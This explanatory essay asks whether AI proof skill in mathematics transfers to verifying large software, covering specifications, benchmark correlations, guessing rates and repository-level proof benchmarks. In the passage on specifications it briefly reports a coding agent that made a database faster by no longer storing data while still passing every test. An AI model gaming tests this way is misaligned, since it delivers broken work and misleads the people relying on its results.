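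All of these cases start with a precise statement, or one that is fairly easy to write, so they do little to weaken Kruer's strongest premise, that most work doesn't come with one. That premise matters more when AI speeds up proofs. If a specification takes experts 20 days and the proof takes another 200, the specification is 9% of the work. If AI cuts the proof to 2 days, the whole job falls from 220 days to 22, and the specification becomes 91% of it. The experts can still leave something out of the specification.

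## The case that everything depends on written specifications

A third group accepts that AI can do the proving but thinks it is limited by what people have written down for it to prove. In their view, skill at compact tasks carries over to a large system only as far as someone has recorded the system's assumptions. When one document includes both the 10-second rule and the 60-second cache, the gas alarm problem becomes a compact, easy task.

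The argument is that a request can leave out information that no amount of reasoning can replace. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user wants to keep a single copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants to remove every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both typed the same words, so an AI that gives both the same answer will be wrong for one of them. It can only do better by learning more from the user or the surrounding code.

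This argument is much older than language models. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that important theorems are usually short and clean, and gave the complexity of specifying real programs as one reason to doubt that verification would work. Their other main reason is weaker now. They thought people trust a proof only after reading, discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this with the proof of a program, but Lean now lets people trust proofs that nobody has read. Lean can't settle the question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser that opens the paper, however: given a precise definition and the vague intuition it should capture, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

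### Two questions a proof checker can't answer

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalized one of the company's software kits after a couple of short prompts, and that this work led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but deny that such a run shows the code is correct. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification services and so benefits if customers believe that proofs need expert care, but their argument doesn't depend on trusting them.

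A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Whether the theorem means anything for a running program depends on two further questions:

1. Does the formal model, the mathematical description that the proof is about, match the code?
2. Does the specification match what people want?

When Claude rewrites a program in Lean, the result is Claude's interpretation of the program, which may leave out what happens after an error. Lean will still accept the proofs. Mismatches of this kind turned up on SysMoBench, a benchmark for formal models of real systems. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator based on a formal definition of the programming language, because correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. A check that takes less work is to run the formal model and the program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.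 *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes how the database company MongoDB did something similar when it generated tests for its C++ and Go code from a formal specification. So engineers have workable methods for the first question, even if they don't always use them.

Runtime Verification used mechanical translation to prove that a routine in Android's Binder driver never panics (aborts on an error), whatever input a user's program sends. The proof is valuable because the routine reads data that an attacker could control, but it doesn't show that the routine does its job, since a routine that ignored its input and did nothing would also never panic.

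Specialists can also get the specification wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptography library, so code that matched the specification exactly would have been wrong. This is Symbolic Software's account in a dispute with Cryspen. Wrong code can also pass tests. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the changed code passed every test.

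The two questions also explain why Cherny's bug fixes are more convincing than a claim of correctness from the same run would be. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a bug report only has to show one bad case, which people can review, whereas a proof covers every case and a single wrong definition can undermine it. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of talking about "formally verified software".

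### Choices that come before the first proof

Tolmach and Klaus use a concurrent queue to show how much a team has to decide before it can prove anything. A queue holds items until a program is ready for them, and a concurrent queue serves several *threads*, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One thread might add payments while another removes and processes them. "The queue is correct" isn't yet a theorem, because someone has to choose the property:

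- Memory safety means that the queue never touches memory it shouldn't. A queue that lost half the payments could still be memory-safe.
- First-in, first-out ordering means that items leave in the order they arrived. A queue that never released anything would never break this rule.
- Linearizability means that each operation behaves as if it happened at a single instant between its start and its finish. If two threads add payments at overlapping times, either payment may come out first. If one thread finished before the other started, its payment must come out first.
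- Lock freedom means that some thread can always make progress, even if others stall. A queue could have this property and still hand out the wrong payment.

The team also needs a *memory model*, the rules for when one processor core's writes become visible to another. Suppose one thread writes a payment into slot 7 and then sets a flag to mark the slot as ready. A second thread checks the flag and, once it is set, reads the slot. If writes always become visible in order, the second thread gets the payment. But many phone processors can make the flag visible first unless the program includes a special instruction, and then the second thread reads the slot's old contents. A proof that assumed writes become visible in order would be valid, but on these processors the queue would still sometimes return an old payment.

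Three more decisions concern the environment the queue runs in. The first is whether a request for memory can fail. The second is whether a function that the queue calls, perhaps to announce a new item, can call the queue again before the first call to the queue has finished. If the queue locks itself during the announcement, the second call may wait forever. The third is which steps are atomic, meaning that other threads can't see them half done. Adding 1 to a counter can take a separate read and write, so if two threads both read 5 and then both write 6, the queue has lost count of an item.

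Even if the memory model and these three questions had only two possible answers each, every property in the list would have 2⁴ = 16 versions. AI could look up some of the answers in a processor manual or in the code that calls the queue. Others depend on what the queue is for. When memory runs out, a video player can drop a frame but a payment system can't drop a payment, and the queue's code may not show which of them it serves. Tolmach and Klaus note that even seL4 took years of expert specification work before any proof mattered.

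### Properties that can't fail

An AI can also propose the property to prove. Hillel Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, looked at specifications that beginners had produced with AI and found that many of them checked almost nothing. In one project, a program may import a file if the policy allows unsigned files or the file is signed. The specification listed two properties to check:

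- If the policy forbids unsigned files and the file is unsigned, the program may not import it.
- If the file is signed, the program may import it.

The rule defines permission as "the policy allows unsigned files or the file is signed". The first property is that an unsigned file has no permission if the policy doesn't allow unsigned files, and the second is that a signed file always has permission. Both follow from the meaning of "or", so they hold however the rest of the program behaves. The specification also contained an error that prevented it from running, so Wayne concluded that its author had never run it.

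Wayne calls such properties "obvious" and thinks the real value of formal methods is in subtle ones, which fail because of timing, chance, or events several steps apart. For the gas alarm, "if the number received is above 50, the siren sounds" is obvious, while "if the gas passes 50 ppm, the siren sounds within 10 seconds" is subtle because the fault appears only in a formal model that includes the cache and the clock. Wayne and a client also asked Claude directly for a good *liveness* property, which requires that something eventually happens, but Claude didn't produce one.

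This is one consultant's experience from March 2026, and Wayne warned that it might be "laughably obsolete by June". There was already a counterexample at the time. An engineer had used AI to write a specification with a much stronger property, that no read may return a version of the data older than one already committed. Wayne suggests that the engineer's expertise helped, or that the system already had a complete specification in another language. Either explanation fits the middle view, because the missing knowledge came from outside the AI.

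People write weak properties too. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends testing general properties instead of single examples, includes a sorting test that checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Even when the property is strong, the formal model can leave out ways the real system fails. If the model assumes that the program always finishes, the theorem doesn't cover a program that hangs. An AI may prove a simplified version of complicated code correct when the bugs were in the parts it left out. The team also has to decide whether to model only the source code or also the compiler, the chip and, for a reactor controller, the physics of the reactor. Each added layer brings the theorem closer to the real system but lengthens the statement that people have to review. Even the model of the lowest layer can be wrong.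 In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which can't happen in a formal model where memory keeps whatever a program writes to it.

### If specifications become cheap

The optimists' best objection is that AI may also make specifications easier to write. Kleppmann expects AI to help write them, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning tests into proofs, so some of the material for specifications already exists in the form of tests.

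AI tools can also find weak specifications automatically. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct results and counting how many of the altered ones the specification rejected. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. Suppose the altered results are an empty list, [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 5]. The specification rejects only the last two, so it scores 50%. Also requiring every shared element to appear in the result raises the score to 100%.

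Another tool, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user choose the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests people can settle a specification by answering questions about examples, without reading formulas.

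That would make the middle view much less restrictive in practice. But the user still supplies the missing information, and Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right. The method can also miss an assumption that all the candidate programs share. If every candidate for the gas alarm assumes that readings are current, the candidates won't differ on that point, so the tool won't prompt the user about it.

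### If some intentions can't be specified

Sceptics can also object that much of what people want from software will never fit in a specification. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) compares the GCC compiler with the Chrome browser. Verifying GCC would be absurdly expensive, but experts know how to do it because CompCert, a verified C compiler, already exists. They don't know what a specification for Chrome would contain, and Galois suspects that no precise and coherent one is possible. Specifications work best for systems with clean mathematics, a clear boundary, an agreed purpose, and a description that stays much the same as the system changes. Galois considers such systems a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

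Keles makes a similar distinction between a car's engine and its seat. An engine, like a database, has a simple interface, but no formula defines a good seat or a good user interface. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) argues that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can't settle it.

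Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gives a mathematical version of the limit. Translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and no algorithm can solve it. This matters less in practice, because people often prove that particular programs stop, and a translator who finds an ambiguous sentence can ask its author.

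The sceptics' objection is strong against claims that a whole product is correct, but safety often depends on narrower claims. A team can prove that a browser never reads outside its own memory without defining what a browser is. The plant's 10-second rule is also easy to state precisely, although someone still has to notice that it is needed.

### What the three views predict

The middle view could become true by definition if its supporters blamed every failure on a missing specification. To test it, researchers have to establish in advance which assumptions are written down. They could give a coding agent the same task twice, once with the requirements scattered and once with all of them in one document. If the middle view is right, the agent should do much better with the document. If skill carries over generally, a strong agent should do well both times, at least when it can find the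 requirements in the project. If mathematics is a misleading guide, many failures should remain even with the document.

| Evidence | Skill carries over | Mathematics misleads | Written specifications decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs in large codebases | Success soon approaches that on single theorems | Success falls as projects differ more from training tasks | Success is high wherever the project states its definitions and assumptions |
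| Specification writing | AI finds most unstated requirements from context | AI writes weak specifications, and experts remain scarce | AI formalizes stated requirements well and misses unstated ones |
| Long assignments | The gap to short tasks closes within a few model generations | Failures and shortcuts persist, even with clear instructions | Collecting the requirements in one place removes most failures |
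| Incidents | Failures become rarer as reasoning improves | Failures continue in unfamiliar situations, even where a rule existed | Most failures involve an assumption that nobody had written down or checked |

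## Do mathematics scores predict other scores?

The case for transfer assumes that one general ability underlies AI's performance on very different tasks. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. Researchers can look for the same kind of correlations in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

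### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Epoch AI published in late 2025, examines the scores behind the index with *principal-component analysis*. This method weights the benchmarks so that the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. Those totals are the first component. The method then repeats this on the differences that the first component leaves unexplained to get the second.

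The first component captured about half the variance (a standard measure of spread) in the scores. Its weights were all positive, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes in real projects) and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. So models that did better at science questions usually did better at fixing bugs too. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

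The second component was much smaller and only borderline distinguishable from chance. Tests where a model operates a computer or does simulated office work had positive weights on it, while vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4 had negative weights. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Among models of equal general capability, those better at long computer tasks tended to be somewhat worse at very hard mathematics.

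There are at least two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Only the deep world gives much reason to expect that a model trained to prove theorems will also become better at maintaining a payment network.

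Epoch AI took the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI had not settled the matter by August 2026. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists the cause of the correlations and how far reinforcement learning generalises as open questions. It gives two signs of flexible reasoning. Models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and they write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. How well they generalise to tasks that are hard to verify is less clear.

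### Different leaders in mathematics and software

Epoch AI now also calculates versions of the index for single fields. It keeps its estimate of each benchmark's difficulty and re-estimates a model's capability from the mathematics benchmarks alone, or from the software engineering ones. A mathematics score above the general score means the model does better at mathematics than at other things.

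Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two leading models of 2026:

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 (a record) | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Someone who chose a model for software work by its mathematics record would have picked the one with the lower software score. The gap is not trivial, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. But this compares only two models, and a difference of a few points can depend on which benchmarks the index includes.

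Claude's advantage in software predates Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found it in most generations of the model, while the mathematics gap may be narrowing. In mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores. People who believe in transfer would expect the gap to narrow, but extra training in mathematics would have the same effect.

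The field scores can't show whether AI's software skill in general is catching up with its mathematical skill. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation scales every field's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Even if AI were improving twice as fast at mathematics as at software engineering, the two sets of scores would rise at the same overall pace.

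### Training a model on mathematics alone

Developers usually train a model on many subjects at once, so comparing finished models can't show what effect the mathematics training had. To isolate that effect, Huan, Li and colleagues trained one 14-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same mathematics problems (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025).

One copy learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, and the other learned by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). A larger model wrote worked solutions, the researchers discarded those with wrong answers, and the second copy learned to reproduce the rest. The imitation training had two versions, and the table gives the one whose solutions included long reasoning.

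| Test (score out of 100) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognising made-up claims) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies finished only 3.7 points apart in competition mathematics, but one had improved at programming and the other had got worse. This difference would not have been visible from the mathematics scores alone. Huan and colleagues saw a similar split among more than 20 publicly available models. Those trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred their gains better than those trained by imitation.

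This is probably because reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. It strengthens solutions the model could already produce, while imitation pushes the model towards another model's way of writing, word by word. Huan and colleagues measured the change by checking how the original model would have ranked each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the text each trained copy wrote. For a request to write an email telling a boss "I am quitting", the ranking had shifted for 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. The copy trained by imitation had begun to fill its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical argument.

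Some of the apparent transfer may not reflect better reasoning. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the index on other reasoning tests is 79.6%. About 87% of the gain behind that figure comes from the planning test, where the original model scored only 10.7. Both kinds of training raised that score to well over 60, so the original model may have scored low just because it didn't give answers in the required form.

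The programming gain is harder to explain away, and it fits Yin and colleagues' later result. But LiveCodeBench problems are compact tasks too, so this experiment doesn't test transfer to large systems either.

### Why correlations shrink among the best models

A buyer choosing a model for important software compares only a few leading models. Among those models, mathematics scores can correlate weakly with other scores even when the correlation across all models since 2019 is high. Statisticians call this *range restriction*.

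Suppose mathematics and dependability have a correlation of *r* across all models, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. The best straight-line prediction of a model's dependability is then *r* times its mathematics score, and the prediction errors have a variance of 1 − *r*².

Now keep only the leading models. Let *u* be the spread of their mathematics scores divided by the spread across all models. The part of dependability that mathematics predicts now has a spread of only *ru*, but the errors are as large as before. Total variance is therefore *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*², and the new correlation is the predictable spread divided by the total spread:

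*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.3, this gives 0.24/√0.4176, or about 0.37. Mathematics scores explain 64% (0.8²) of the variance in dependability across all models but only 14% (0.37²) among the leaders. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two randomly chosen models, the one better at mathematics is also more dependable about 80% of the time in the full group and 62% of the time among the leaders, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

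The 0.8 and the 0.3 are illustrations, and 0.8 is probably too high. Epoch AI's median correlation between categories was 0.68, and those categories all measured capability, not dependability. With *r* = 0.68 and the same *u*, the correlation among the leaders would be about 0.27. That figure is approximate because 0.68 is a rank correlation and the formula is for ordinary correlations. The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship and prediction errors of the same size for strong and weak models.

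Epoch AI's data have the same problem. Its METR Time Horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer model would score higher on almost any test. Epoch AI notes that such wide ranges help explain some high correlations on tests where current models' scores differ, including FrontierMath.

A test that is nearly too easy for the models also makes their ranking less reliable. Epoch AI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If *α* = 0.2, models with capabilities of 160 and 165 should score 50% and 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 160, but 98.2% and 99.3% on one of difficulty 140. With about 40 questions, the second gap is less than half a question, so luck could easily reverse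 the order.

GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is almost perfect. The test still separates the leading models from weak ones, but it is now little help in judging which leading model is more dependable. Harder mathematics tests would spread the leaders' scores out again, but they would not help predict the part of dependability that is unrelated to mathematics.

### Strong reasoning and frequent guessing

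A highly capable model can still be undependable, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the testing firm's overall index, hard physics problems, a test of reasoning and knowledge, and factual accuracy. But at its highest effort setting, it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly.

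The 59% comes from AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

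GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is calculated only from the questions it got wrong or declined, so it doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50% (20 of 40), but only 25% of its answers are wrong (20 of 80).

The most knowledgeable model isn't necessarily the one that makes the fewest false statements. Before the newest releases, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on this test, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Their published scores imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

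| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |

Fable 5.1 gave 9 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on what a wrong answer costs.

Ordinary scoring encourages guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. In formal mathematics, a bad guess does little harm because the proof checker rejects it. Training and selecting a model on such tasks therefore gives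 it little incentive to learn when to decline.

Guessing can also change without a matching change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Those results came from an earlier version of the test, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%. The problem therefore looks fixable, but you can't tell from a mathematics score whether a developer has fixed it.

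### Average capability and failure rates

An average score counts every failure equally, whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose one model fails on 40 of 1,000 changes to a system but warns the user about 35 of them, while another fails on only 20 but gives no warning. The second model scores higher, 98% against 96%, but leaves 20 hidden faults instead of 5. Mathematics scores might predict both scores fairly well without helping to predict whether a model warns users about its failures.

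A high rank also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's harsh judgement, but a test with fully stated problems can't detect that kind of failure.

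The guessing rate is not a failure rate for software either, because factual questions test what a model knows, while a coding agent can often open a file and check. The programmer of the gas alarm could have checked too, but assumed that the reading was current. An AI in the same position might look up the cache's 60 seconds, ask how old a reading can be, or make the same assumption. Finding out how often it does each requires testing it on work where the request leaves out the answer.

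## Proving theorems inside large codebases

The most direct way to test transfer is to give AI systems the same job, proving a stated theorem, in both mathematics and software. In both cases, a proof assistant checks the result and someone has already written the specification, so the systems don't have to infer unstated requirements. The main difference is that a competition problem uses definitions from a shared mathematical library, while a theorem about software usually also depends on definitions and *lemmas* (smaller results used to prove larger ones) that exist only in its own project.

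The usual mathematical test is PutnamBench, a set of 672 formalized problems from the Putnam competition, and AI systems have now solved all of them. Requena and colleagues' simple agent solved 365 with Claude Opus 4.5. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports solving all 672 with Claude Opus 5 at an average cost of $4.72, and lists another system that did it for 17 cents a problem. Scores on software proofs from early 2026 were much lower, but the models in those tests also had far less help.

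### Five hundred theorems from working projects

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 theorems from 23 open-source Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. It excludes theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove by itself. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 items from other files in its project, while a PutnamBench theorem depends on none.

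Most models had eight attempts at each theorem, with up to three rounds of repair after Lean reported errors. Xin and colleagues ran the test under two conditions:

- With *curated* context, the prompt included the project definitions and lemmas from other files that the original proof used. An engineer starting a new proof wouldn't have this list.
- With *full-repository* context, the prompt also included the project's other definitions and lemmas, up to the limit of what the model could read.

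| Model | Curated | Full repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Goedel-Prover-V2, a much smaller model that specialises in proving theorems in Lean, ran without the repair rounds. Its low score suggests that skill at mathematical proofs doesn't automatically carry over, but Xin and colleagues didn't separate the effects of its training, size and limited attempts.

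Gemini 3 Pro failed to prove 59% of the theorems even when given the lemmas it needed from other files, so finding those lemmas can't be the only difficulty. Adding the rest of the project raised its failure rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

The two largest projects were much harder. Gemini proved 17.6% of their 119 theorems with curated context and 10.9% with the full repository, against 47.6% and 43.7% for the other 21 projects. The full contents of the two largest projects averaged 2.9 million tokens, but their curated prompts were about as long as those for the other projects, roughly 6,300 tokens against 5,400. Since the gap with curated prompts was still 30 points, something other than the amount of text must make these theorems harder.

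### What neighbouring lemmas and proofs contribute

Even the curated condition left out the lemmas that appear earlier in the same file, which an engineer would have. For a side comparison with Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic that needs a compiled project, Xin and colleagues adapted 100 of the theorems and left the earlier lemmas visible. Aristotle proved 69 of them and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65. When the researchers hid the lemmas again, Gemini proved 41. Seeing the earlier lemmas therefore let Gemini prove 24 more theorems, while Aristotle, with its specialised search, led it by only 4.

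An older study, *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025), measured the same effect in Rocq. It gave models one attempt at each theorem in two projects, with no feedback. The hs-to-coq project contains translated Haskell code, and Verdi verifies systems that run on several computers. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates.

| In the prompt | hs-to-coq (187 theorems) | Verdi (579 theorems) |
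| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier part of the file, plus dependencies | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Earlier part of the file only | 44.4% | 29.4% |
| Dependencies only | 39.0% | 20.2% |
| Neither | 25.7% | 6.6% |

"Dependencies" here means the statements of the definitions and lemmas that the original proof used. On Verdi, the earlier part of the file helped models more than the dependencies did, possibly because it also contains finished proofs that show how the project's authors used their lemmas. The earlier text may also have helped models recall memorized proofs, since some of the longer proofs they wrote for Verdi were identical to the published ones.

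A single lemma in the prompt can make a proof much shorter. A theorem in Verdi had a 24-line proof by induction. OpenAI's o4-mini proved it in four steps because the prompt included the theorem just above it in the file, which was its *contrapositive* (the equivalent claim "if not B, then not A" instead of "if A, then B"). Without that theorem, a model would probably have had to rediscover the longer argument.

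Zhong and Si (2025), in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*, tried to supply such context automatically. Their benchmark, RVBench, has 755 tasks from four projects written in Verus. For each task, a search tool gave GPT-4o similar finished proofs and a list of possibly useful functions. They call a task simple if its proof uses no other proof function, and complex if it does. Summed over the four projects, the number of simple tasks solved doubled with the search tool, from 17 to 34 of 82, but the number of complex tasks solved rose only from 94 to 119 of 673. In the largest project, a security module for virtual machines, GPT-4o solved 52 of 331 complex tasks both with and without the search tool.

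They also tried replacing the search tool's list with the functions that the original proof used. With those, GPT-4o solved 22 of one project's 129 tasks, compared with 27 using the search tool's own list and 21 with no added context. The differences are small and GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the result agrees with the Rocq study that having the names of the right lemmas isn't enough if the model can't work out how they fit together.

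### One attempt without a proof checker

Results on cryptographic software contrast sharply with those in mathematics. *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,284 proof obligations from a library that Amazon uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Experts had already proved all of them in the HOL Light proof assistant. The largest group, 859 obligations, concerns whether whole routines of machine code are correct. Each proof must show that running the instructions from a given state of the processor's registers and memory produces the final contents the specification requires. GPT-5.3-Codex proved 4.4% of the obligations at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort. A different system, Aleph, had reached 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark PutnamBench.

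These two numbers come from very different conditions. GPT-5.3-Codex had one attempt at each obligation and couldn't run HOL Light. Its prompt contained the theorem and one worked example, but not the project's definitions. Lwin's agent ran Lean a median of 7 times, and as many as 56, before submitting an accepted proof of a PutnamBench problem. Aleph spent an average of $74 per problem in a later run that solved the whole set.

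The set-up made even easy obligations harder to prove. One was to show that, for two strings of bits *p* and *q*, "*p* or not *q*" equals "not (not *p* and *q*)". Any student of logic could confirm this, and the published proof has only two steps, but the second is a HOL Light command called WORD_BITWISE_TAC. A model that didn't recall the command couldn't look it up or check a guess. Rao and colleagues call the scores an initial baseline. The 94-point gap reflects the missing tools, the less familiar proof language and the number of attempts, as well as any difference in skill.

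The same problem affects a benchmark of *verification conditions*, the logical statements that a tool generates from a program and its specification. If all of a program's conditions are true, the program meets the specification. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 of them, half from C code such as parts of the Linux kernel. The best AI prover, Minilang, proved 2.08% with one attempt at each. Sledgehammer, an older tool that passes problems to conventional automatic provers, proved 18%. Minilang did worse even though it can call Sledgehammer.

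These conditions are harder than an engineer would normally face. Xu and colleagues deleted the hints that programmers had written for the automatic provers, then chose a mix of formulas. The strongest conventional prover in the original toolchain could solve only about a fifth of them. The formulas are also long, with 295 operations on average. More than 24% of the AI-written Isabelle proofs contained syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. A proof checker reports such errors immediately, but these models had no chance to correct them.

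More attempts without feedback would not have closed the gap. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 1.67% of the conditions in one attempt and 3.00% in eight. If every attempt had an independent 1.67% chance of success, eight attempts would have reached 1 − 0.9833⁸, or 12.6%. Minilang came closer to the rate expected from independent attempts, proving 11.46% against a predicted 15.5%. Retrying without feedback mostly led to the same failures, which is consistent with the gain from feedback that Requena and colleagues found.

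The gap between mathematics and software also depends on which mathematics scores one uses. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 88.1% of an easier set of competition problems, given 32 attempts at each, but Xu and colleagues report a score of only 13.09% on PutnamBench. Its 5.6% on VeriSoftBench is a much smaller drop from the PutnamBench score. Much of the apparent gap in early 2026 came from comparing the best mathematics systems with much simpler set-ups for software.

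### The same theorems with newer agents

By October 2026, several coding agents could prove nearly all of the 100 theorems that Xin and colleagues had adapted for Aristotle. Lwin ran them with eight attempts and up to three runs of Lean per attempt:

| Agent | Model and effort | Theorems proved (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, highest | 100 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5, low | 99 |
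| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5, low | 96 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 97 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 93 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 67 |

These general-purpose agents have no special training in the projects involved. Lwin's system adds a search tool for Lean statements and a second model that reviews each proof. Using it, Claude Code and Codex reached 100 with all three models.

The last two rows show the same model at the same effort but differ by 26 theorems, so the agent software matters as well as the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been tested only in OpenCode, it would have looked hardly better at these theorems than Gemini 3 Pro.

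Lwin tested only 100 of VeriSoftBench's 500 theorems, so the results don't show that AI has solved the benchmark. Of those 100, 47 came from a single project, clean. Of the two large projects where Gemini did worst, one contributed five theorems and the other none. The subset is also the version in which earlier lemmas in the same file stay visible.

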